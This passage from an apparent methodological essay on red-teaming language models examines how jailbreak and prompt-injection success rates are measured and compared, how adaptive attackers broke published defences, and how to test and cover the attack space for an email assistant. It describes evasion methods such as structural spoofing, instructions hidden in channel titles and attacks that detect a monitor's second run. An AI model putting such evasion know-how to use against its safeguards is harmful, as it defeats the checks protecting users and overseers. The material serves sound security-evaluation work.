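Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming studies routinely compare attack success rates that estimate different quantities. They compare this to medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug were alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old one were alive after three, the figures would not show that the new drug was better. A larger trial would not help, because the two rates measure survival over different periods.

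A study by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for the automated search GCG. The new attack leaves the request unchanged and samples the model's replies under different settings. The researchers took eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack counted as a success if a judge found that reply harmful. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 steps of the search and then took a single reply.

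The 89% is therefore close to an ASR at 392, while the 31% is an ASR at 1. This difference in counting alone could produce most of the gap, because a request with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply on each try has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search had worked. The new attack might still have done better, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

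#### How settings that change nothing can seem to matter

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature.

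These results are compatible because the average success rate can stay the same while the rates for individual requests change. If one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, the average is 20%, and after 49 tries an attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on exactly one of them, for an ASR at 49 of 50%. If both succeed 20% of the time, the average is still 20%, but the attacker will almost certainly succeed on both. Raising the temperature had a similar effect. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but a larger number went from practically no chance to a small one, which is enough for an attacker with 49 tries.

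#### The plain repetition baseline

An attack that needs many attempts should at least succeed more often than the undisguised request repeated the same number of times. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 tries per request, but they tried each undisguised request only once as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%.

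Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 undisguised requests 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests drew at least one reply that was judged harmful. Most of the 17 methods had scored below 60%. The best jailbreak scored 88%, but that figure comes from a different judge, so the five-point gap does not reliably measure the jailbreak's advantage over repetition. Some of the requests were also not very harmful to begin with, which would inflate both figures. Even so, repetition seems to account for a large part of what the sophisticated methods achieved.

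#### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together are enough to justify comparing two rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. For two versions of the email assistant, both rates must use the same mix of goals, definition of success and number of attempts, and involve attackers with the same access and resources. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate is a good estimate of its quantity. The goals tested must represent the goals that matter, and the judge's errors must not favour one version.

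Some differences between tests are harmless because they are what the comparison is meant to measure. A developer who wants to know whether a new filter works should change only the filter. A buyer choosing between two products may want to compare them with all their filters on, in which case the mailbox, the goals and the attacker should stay the same.

Published studies often do not explain how they calculated their rates, and nobody can convert one kind of rate into another without detailed records. The red team should therefore keep the result of every attempt, labelled with its goal, attack, order and configuration, so that it can calculate any of these measures later.

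### Figures from the developers

AI developers publish many of their resistance figures in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Anthropic reports its injection results separately for four kinds of environment: coding, general tool use, operating a graphical interface and browsing the web. For some of these it gives figures with safeguards on and off:

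| Model | Environment | Counted by | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Attempt | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The Opus 4.8 figures, which VentureBeat took from the card of 28 May 2026, are for the model when it reasons before acting. With reasoning switched off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments.

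The safeguards seem much less effective in the middle row, but this may be mostly because of how successes are counted. Suppose a filter cuts the success rate per attempt from 5% to 1%. Over 200 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls only from almost 100% to 87%. A developer should judge a filter by the attacker's chance of success over as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

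"Safeguards on" can also mean different things for the same model. In its browser tests from late 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and measured the share of attacks that succeeded. For Opus 4.5, the safeguards Anthropic was replacing lowered the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new ones lowered it to 1.4%. Across the four models tested, the rates ranged from 8.0% to 13.8% without safeguards and from 1.4% to 2.4% with the new ones, so every model with the new safeguards had a lower rate than any model without safeguards.

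Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in prompt injection resistance were in coding, browsing and graphical interfaces. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted an attack success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios. The size of the improvement depends on whether one compares this with Opus 4.8's rate of 31.5% without safeguards or 0.5% with them.

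The benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and the US has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work widely. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The simple formula gives 3.0% and 7.2% for 15 attempts, so it overestimates the failure rates here too.

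In September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most resistant model yet on this benchmark. The company tested the publicly available version, in which a classifier can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, so the result covers both models. In principle, this arrangement could let some attacks through, because an injection that Fable 5.1 would have resisted may work on Opus 4.8. This is still the right version to test for customers who will use it.

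OpenAI reports robustness, the share of tests that the model passes. In October 2026, it gave GPT-6 Sol scores of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The failure rates are therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, which means the model failed nearly 300 times as often on indirect injections. The indirect failure rate matters more for an email assistant.

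### Why different test sets do not make one ranking

These results can't be compared directly because the companies used different attacks, scenarios and definitions of success. Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts and GPT-6 Sol on 2.87% of indirect injections, but this roughly 14-fold difference may reflect stronger attacks in one set. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services such as a mail account. Those results are weak evidence of how the model would do in a browser or against new attacks.

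Comparing attack success rates across tests can be misleading, as Anthropic's browser results show. Without safeguards, the rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in an earlier set of results and 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8 in a later set. The most likely explanation is that the test had become much harder while the models were improving, since within the later set the rate fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

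Changing the mix of attacks in a test can reverse a ranking even if no attack gets stronger. Suppose assistant A fails on 1% of injections in emails and 9% of those in web pages, while assistant B fails on 5% and 3%. On a test that is four-fifths emails, A fails on 2.6% of injections and B on 4.6%. On one that is four-fifths web pages, A fails on 7.4% and B on 3.4%. If A's developer publishes its result from the first test and B's developer publishes its result from the second, customers will see 2.6% against 3.4% and choose A, even if they mostly want an assistant to browse the web.

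Models need equal treatment even on a shared test set. On the benchmark that Opus 4.5 failed 63% of the time in 100 attempts, The Decoder reported rates of up to 92% for rivals including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. These results are a much better basis for a ranking than results from separate tests, but a fixed set of attacks favours a model whose developer has already seen similar ones. For example, a company that trains its model on the attacks it received after the arena should do better on a benchmark drawn from the same contest, but the model may not have become more resistant to other attacks.

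Once every model scores close to zero, a test can no longer separate them, and developers have good reason to move to a harder one. TechFeed reports that the current Gray Swan benchmark replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly stopped failing it, and Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI's latest models have nearly stopped failing the commonly used robustness tests. Changing tests makes it harder to compare results over time. For example, the single-attempt figures of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8 come from different benchmarks, so the drop isn't reliable evidence of steady progress. Developers could make the results comparable by running a few older models on the new test.

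A low score may also reflect weak attacks more than a resistant model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on long office tasks, reports successes against models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark had broken. PromptArmor is a security company and gains from showing that models are vulnerable, so its success rates deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's. But a single genuine success is enough to show that a model can be broken despite zeros on other tests.

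## Testing defences against attackers who adapt to them

The developer of the email assistant could collect 200 known injection emails, train a filter until it blocks 198 of them, and truthfully report an attack success rate of 1%. This is a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive test, attackers design or optimise their attacks against the specific defence being tested. Many defences that do well on static tests fail almost completely on adaptive ones.

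### Why a fixed list overstates resistance

A static test estimates the average success rate of a fixed list of attacks against a defence, while a real attacker looks for the attack most likely to succeed among all those they can write. A developer who tunes the defence on the list lowers the average, but the strongest attack may still work as well as before. Using a list the developer has never seen avoids this problem, but it still doesn't test the defence against an attacker who notices that one attack failed and tries a different one.

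Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much adapting helps an attacker against two small open models. They tried each of 300 harmful requests once, then let a language model rewrite each request up to ten times, reading the target's reply after every failure. On the undefended Qwen model, the share of requests that succeeded rose from 34.0% to 74.3%. With the best defence, which added warnings to the prompt and had the model review its own answers, the share rose from 9.7% to 45.0%.

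Most of the increase on Qwen came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the replies still succeeded on 70 without the defence and 41 with it. Testers can therefore correct part of the error in a static test by allowing more attempts. A static test could also mislead a developer choosing between defences, because on the other model, Llama, which of two defences appeared stronger depended on whether the test was static or adaptive.

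### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which supposedly withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven worked by obscuring the gradient that attackers use to find images that fool the classifier. Those images still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them.

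A defence might pass each picture *x* through a clean-up step *g* before classifying it with a model *f*. If *g* has no usable gradient, an attack that needs the gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) fails. But a clean-up step changes the picture only slightly, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, and the attacker can treat the derivative of *g* as 1. The attacker runs the real clean-up step, computes the gradient of *f* at the cleaned picture and uses it in place of the gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)). Against defences that alter the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.

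With methods like these, Athalye and his co-authors cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh. The two defences that did not spoil the gradient both used adversarial training, or training the classifier on attacks. The better one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

The same paper lists signs that a test is faulty. One is that attackers who can see the model's internals do worse than attackers who cannot. Another is that allowing larger changes to the picture does not raise the success rate. Since more access or freedom cannot weaken the best possible attack, the testers in both cases have failed to find it. Similarly, if testers who have read the code of an email assistant's filter do worse than testers who have not, they need better attacks.

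Defence designers responded by running adaptive tests, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that people have to tailor each attack by hand. Language models can now do some of this tailoring, but a claim that a defence survived "adaptive attacks" still means little if the attacks were weak.

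### Adversarial play against Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that a specially trained opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, at a superhuman setting. It also reported that training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a blind spot. KataGo did not detect when a ring-shaped group of its stones was about to be captured. These losses came in a game where robustness ought to be easier to achieve, because the rules allow only certain moves, the winner is clear, and the best programs play far better than any human.

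Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing this. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, adding positions from the attack to the training data. The improved program never lost to the original opponent. The researchers then trained that opponent further against the improved program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had taken, and the opponent's win rate rose to 92%. The developer also added positions from the newer attacks, but another opponent won 56% of its games against the resulting version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

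The second approach alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program could beat all eight opponents it had trained against, but a new opponent won 81% of its games after training with less than 5% of the program's computing power. The defence did help, as that opponent's win rate fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as much. However, the ninth-round opponent, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of its games when the program searched much more deeply.

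The third approach used a different type of neural network, and the new program lost 78% of its games to an opponent adapted to it. KataGo's developer, commenting on the post *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that this attack and the new opponent's attack in the second experiment both still used the ring weakness. The programs had learned to handle the rings they met in training but not rings in general, although people can easily teach a beginner to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources compared with finding one, so a program's record against old opponents is poor evidence of how it will do against a new one.

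### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues applied the same approach to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences fall into four families:

- Prompting defences add or rearrange text. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known attacks.
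- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate model to spot attacks.
- Secret-knowledge defences set a hidden trap. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task, and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions.

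The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence: reinforcement learning, the search program or, in one case, gradients. They also adapted the attacks to their targets. They gave the attacking model in the reinforcement-learning experiments the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and gave the search program the filters' confidence scores.

MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the search program raised this to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The search program attacked the remaining defences in a common set of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The static test used a single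 attack template:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
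| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

GPT-5 mini had a static success rate of 0% with every defence and with none, so the static test could not have shown whether any of the defences helped on that model. In the search results, the choice of model often mattered more than the choice of defence, since GPT-5 mini without any defence did better than Gemini with six of the seven. PIGuard reduced the success rate on both models, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed with Gemini.

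Nasr and colleagues concluded that the prompting defences provided no extra resistance. The drop from 75% to 47% for Spotlighting on GPT-5 mini fits that conclusion poorly, but the search was run only once per scenario, so this is weak evidence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 mini too.

Part of the gap between the static and search columns comes from the number of attempts, as in Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment. An experiment with MELON gives a better idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. On the Llama 3.3 70B model, the search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without a description of how MELON worked, and in 95% with a full description. With the full description, it found attacks that detected MELON's second run and did nothing suspicious during it.

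*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a later study with different attacks, found a smaller gap in the same direction. For each of several defences, it compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

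#### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues' contest, in which people broke every scenario, covered five of the defences. For each, the organisers set up the same task with and without the defence and did not tell contestants which was which. The defences had inconsistent effects on the success rate per submission. MELON cut the rate on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Spotlighting may not have caused that increase, because contestants chose how often to submit and could reuse an attack that had worked on another challenge. The contest is good evidence that people can get past these defences, but it does not reliably measure how much each one slows them down.

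#### What follows from the study

The researchers say they did not set out to rank the defences, and that the success rates are not all comparable because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. They also say the results do not show how much effort a real attacker would need, because the attacker in the study had so much computing power. Even so, they think filters are worth having, since filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. They warn developers not to treat the study's attacks as a new target, because a defence that stops these attacks may still fail against others.

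### A model trained against its attacker

OpenAI reports a result that seems to point the other way. When GPT-Red attacks GPT-5.6 Sol with direct injections, only about one attempt in 2,000 (0.05%) succeeds. GPT-Red can adapt, and it broke nearly all of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, so it is not a weak attacker. The test used environments that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the model cannot have succeeded just by memorising the tasks. OpenAI says the model's general abilities did not suffer and it did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

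However, GPT-Red, the model that tested GPT-5.6, had also written attacks used to train it. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before generating those attacks, so GPT-5.6 had already practised against the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to write. Similarly, the Go program that went through nine rounds of training beat all the earlier opponents it had trained against.

OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5.6 give very different figures, depending on how far the attacks were from the training material:

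| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections in new environments | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red attacking live in a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Under 4% |
| Indirect injections from held-out attacks, datasets and domains | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Human attacks from the arena, replayed | 0% |

The tests in the third row are deliberately hard. For one of them, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Wallace and colleagues note that errors in labelling and scoring sometimes prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Even so, the figures show that the 0.05% applies to one kind of attack and is weak evidence about others.

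None of the four tests used an attacker that was both unfamiliar to GPT-5.6 and able to adapt to it. GPT-Red adapts, but GPT-5.6 had trained on its output. The human-written attacks came from a different source, but their writers had aimed them at older models and could not revise them. A stronger test would let a new attacker, built by a different method or organisation, practise on GPT-5.6. OpenAI could also continue training GPT-Red against the finished model, as Tseng and colleagues did with their Go opponents.

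Experiments on smaller models suggest what such a test might find. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a Qwen model trained against its own attacker. After training, that attacker jailbroke the model 11.3% of the time, down from 55.6%. Two other methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, so the training also helped against attackers not used in it. But GCG, whose attacks need not be readable, succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6% against the original model but more than double the rate of the attacker used in training.

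A system that resists every attack in a test can also fail when a stronger attacker uses the same method. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, using 16 copies of an attacking model that shared notes and their best attempts. When the attacker was any of three weaker Gemini models, no attacks succeeded with 150 queries per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself with the same number of queries, it succeeded in 13 scenarios, and raising the budget to 320 queries increased this to 34.

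These figures do not estimate how often a thief would succeed. The researchers had switched off Google's safeguards outside the model, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading. A model might follow such an instruction and still refuse to send a contract to a stranger. But the experiment shows how much a good test result can depend on the attacker. Recent Gemini models also fail on less than 1% of the arena's human attacks when testers replay them.

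### A protocol for validation

These studies suggest the following procedure for testing a defence on the email assistant:

1. **Freeze the system.** The team records the exact model, instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and nobody changes them until the test ends. If the developer repairs each weakness as it appears, the results describe a series of different systems.
2. **Disclose the defence.** The attackers get a description of how it works and, if possible, its code. The developer withholds only what a real attacker could not learn, such as passwords.
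3. **Set a large budget.** The team runs each automated attack several times and records how many attempts each success took. If Kurakin and colleagues had stopped at 150 queries, they would have missed 21 of the 34 scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon failed.
4. **Use several families of attack.** At least one should be a kind that the developer has neither trained on nor tuned the defence against.
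5. **Add human experts.** They can look for routes that nobody has programmed an attacker to try.
6. **Check ordinary performance.** The frozen system has to do its normal work with the defence on. Bayoumi and colleagues' best defence roughly doubled the share of harmless requests that Qwen refused, from 9.6% to 19.6%, and more than tripled it on Llama, from 8.0% to 25.6%.

The fourth step matters because a team that uses only one family of attacks can miss a lot. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG with TAP, in which one language model writes and revises the attacks and another scores them. On a small Qwen model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though only GCG had access to the model's internals. A team that used only GCG would have reported about half the success rate. The choice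 of attacking model also mattered, because some safety-trained models refused to write attacks.

The team should run the same attacks on the assistant without the defence. Otherwise it may credit the defence with resistance that comes from the model, a mistake that a static test of GPT-5 mini would have led to. It should also withhold the unfamiliar family of attacks from the developer after the test, because the attacks are no longer unfamiliar once the developer has trained on them.

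Surviving all six steps does not prove that a defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues say an empirical test can at most "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*", and that testers should try as hard as they can to break it.

### Are such attackers realistic?

A developer might object that nobody will study the filter's code, run a team of attacking models and make hundreds of attempts just to win one contract. Some evidence supports this. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and they conclude that an attacker who cannot query the target faces a real barrier. A stranger who emails somebody else's assistant also gets much less feedback than the attackers in most of these studies.

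But many of the successful attacks needed few resources. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker was a small, freely available model running on a consumer graphics card. It had no information about the defence and made at most ten attempts per request, yet it beat the best defence on 45% of requests. In its successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues' search program needed a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. Someone with their own subscription to the email assistant could make that many attempts in an afternoon.

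Attackers also improve after a product's release. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks by the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 79 of 100 scenarios, but resisted attacks by Gemini 4 Argon in only 31. An attacker that seems unrealistically strong during testing may be ordinary a year later.

The objection is therefore a better argument for testing at several budgets than for leaving out the strong attacker. If the assistant resists strangers who get five blind attempts but fails against someone who can practise for a day, the developer should know both. The developer could then limit how fast new accounts can query the assistant, or watch for customers who seem to be practising.

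### Defences that limit what an injection can do

All these tests check whether anyone can make the model obey the wrong instruction. A developer can instead design the assistant so that obeying it does little harm. David C, for example, advises blocking outgoing mail while the assistant processes messages from outsiders, so that the surrounding software will not send the contract even if the model follows the injected instruction.

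Plan-then-execute designs apply this idea more generally. The assistant reads the user's request and lists the tools it will use before it looks at any emails. The software then carries out that list and nothing else. Because the list depends only on the request, no email can add a forwarding step to a plan for writing a summary. This holds for every possible email, whereas a test covers only the emails that somebody tried.

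Nasr and colleagues left such designs, including CaMeL, out of their search experiments because the attack was certain to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and make an assistant noticeably less useful. For example, if a user asks the assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email says, the assistant cannot plan the steps before reading the email.

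The guarantee covers which tools the assistant uses, but an attacker may not need to change them. If the plan is to reply to the address given in a message, the attacker can supply the address. An injected email can also plant a false statement in a summary of the morning's mail. Information-flow control, used in a design called FIDES, addresses some of the remaining risk. The software labels data by source or confidentiality and blocks actions that would break a rule about those labels, such as sending confidential text to an outside address. This protects the contract only if the labels and rules are right, and it does not ensure that the summary is accurate.

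A guarantee can also be too narrow to be of much use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that some defences for image classifiers come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. But that size is typically smaller than the changes people fail to notice, so an attacker can make a change that is too large for the guarantee to cover but still too small for people to notice.

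A check in ordinary program code can be useful even without a proof. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models with nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The attacker's prompts could not change the filter's rules, but such a filter protects only the information and output channels its programmers anticipated.

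In Owiredu-Ashley's case of the calendar invitation, the defence had removed the email tool, but the agent passed the information on through another tool. A red team testing an assistant with limits like these should spend less time on the wording of injections and more on the limits themselves. It can look for another tool that can do what a blocked one did, values a fixed plan takes from untrusted mail, and tasks the developer exempted from the limits because they would otherwise be impossible.

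## Measuring how much of the attack space was covered

A red team can attack an email assistant thousands of times and still test only a few kinds of attack. If every attempt is an English email that impersonates the IT department, the results don't show how the assistant handles calendar invitations, coded text or emails in Thai. Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of attack that a programme has tried, and the team has to measure it separately from how often attacks succeed.

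### A coverage table for the email assistant

For most AI systems the possibilities vary along six dimensions: the attacker's technique and goal, the entry point, the language, the kind of user, and the length of the conversation. After its first week, the red team's table might look like this:

| Dimension | Tried | Not yet tried | Share tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Plain commands, fake system messages, persuasion | Disguised text, role-play, forced reply formats | 3 of 6 |
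| Goal | Steal the contract, plant a false statement in a summary | Delete an invoice, stop the assistant working | 2 of 4 |
| Entry point | Message body, attachment | Subject line, calendar invitation | 2 of 4 |
| Language | English, French | Eight others that customers use | 2 of 10 |
| Kind of user | Asks for summaries | Lets the assistant answer mail alone | 1 of 2 |
| Conversation length | One email | Several emails over a week | 1 of 2 |

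The team has tried at most 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 24 of the 6 × 4 × 4 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 3,840 possible combinations, or 0.6%, even though most rows look half finished. Combinations matter because a filter that catches fake system messages in English emails may miss them in Thai attachments. Testing all 3,840 is rarely practical. A common compromise in software testing is to test every pair of values, such as each technique with each language, at least once. Here that takes at least 60 tests, since there are six techniques and ten languages and each test uses one of each. The team can spend the rest of its time on the combinations that would do the most damage.

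The table should also record the number of attempts and their results, because one failed email is much weaker evidence than 500 attempts by an expert. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker from Google that keeps a map of this kind. The map separates combinations that failed from those nobody has tested, and the researchers do not treat a failed attempt as proof of security. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google test result that supports this caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one specific technique. The general attacker had evidently not used that technique as effectively as it could have.

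Some researchers count only successes. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, divide threats into *k* categories and define coverage as

coverage = (1/*k*) × (number of categories in which at least one attack scored above a threshold).

Under this definition, a thousand variants of one jailbreak count the same as one. This makes the measure useful for comparing attackers on the same target, but it also falls when the target gets better at resisting attacks. Damianakis and Psounis built an attack program, AutoPI, that works through a list of 34 techniques. On an open-weight Qwen model, 31 succeeded at least once. On Claude Haiku 5.5 only nine did, partly because the researchers ran fewer scenarios and labelled successes more strictly. A reader who saw only the second figure might think the program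 had neglected 25 techniques, when it had tried them and failed. The red team should therefore separately report the share of techniques it tried and the share that worked.

### What public taxonomies contribute and miss

The "not yet tried" column can contain only attacks that somebody thought to list. Public taxonomies help because they include ideas a small team might miss. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities, OWASP publishes lists of the main risks, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques used against AI systems.

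These lists have different gaps. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), an earlier survey of prompt injection, examined 44 taxonomies and labelling schemes with 1,488 categories between them. Nearly half the categories concerned something other than how an attacker constructs the text, such as the goal or the means of delivery. Only eight of the 29 schemes it compares in most detail have a category for structural spoofing, in which the attacker formats text to look as if it came from a trusted source. MITRE ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not. In a sample of 4,000 attack templates from the LLMail-Inject contest, 76% used structural spoofing, so a team that worked only from the NIST or OWASP list could omit one of the most common techniques against email assistants.

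The survey proposes its own taxonomy, PIAtlas, which sorts attacks into six classes by what the attacker changes: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the reply. The technique row of the table above uses these classes. They divide into 34 techniques and about 130 sub-techniques. Coverage depends heavily on which level is counted, so a coverage figure means little without the list it was measured against. AutoPI's successes on Qwen covered all six classes, but 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques.

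Damianakis and Psounis also used PIAtlas to check benchmarks often used to evaluate agent defences. AgentDojo and three others each covered only two to four of the six classes, and none contained an attack that places the model in a fictional role or situation. The LLMail-Inject contestants, who had to get past working defences, used a different mix of attacks. Disguised text appeared in 69% of their sampled templates, compared with 5% of the templates from thirteen benchmarks, and persuasion appeared in 67%, compared with 29%. Role-play was rarer in the contest than in the benchmarks. The greater use of disguise makes sense, because an attacker has more reason to disguise an instruction when a filter is screening for it. However, all the contest templates targeted one simulated email assistant, so part of the difference may come from the setting.

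None of the 1,488 existing categories required adding a seventh class to PIAtlas's six. This is good evidence that PIAtlas covers the attacks people have already described, but weaker evidence that it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Its makers call the six classes a heuristic approximation. By design, PIAtlas also leaves out the attacker's goal, the entry point and the structure of multi-turn conversations. These omissions matter in practice. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and concluded that in many of them the wording was ordinary and the decisive trick was the delivery, such as hiding the text from human readers.

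A taxonomy can therefore supply the entries for the technique row, but people or programs must study the particular system to fill in the other rows. In one of He and colleagues' tests, their program hid instructions in the title of a chat channel that contained no messages. The agent read the title and invited outsiders into the workspace. A team that had listed only messages as entry points would have missed this. For the email assistant, the equivalent might be a folder name or a sender's display name.

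### Why a count of successes is not coverage

An attacker that learns from its successes tends to repeat them, as Perez and colleagues found when one word came to dominate their program's questions. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing during training. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and the defender was trained at the same time. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 forbidden requests. Tava converted the attacks into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts, and calculated the average distance between attacks written for the same request.

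By the end of the three runs, the average distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's, while the success rate on the first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The attacks did not narrow immediately, and in two runs they became more varied first. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the confidence intervals less trustworthy, but the final distances were very similar across the three runs.

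A study by He and colleagues shows that success rate and coverage can rank testing strategies in opposite orders. They count a flaw as distinct if it has a new combination of consequence, method and entry point. When their program only refined promising attacks, 45.5% of its tests succeeded and it found 24 distinct flaws. When it only explored new combinations, 40.0% succeeded but it found 81. When it used both strategies, 52.4% succeeded and it found 96.

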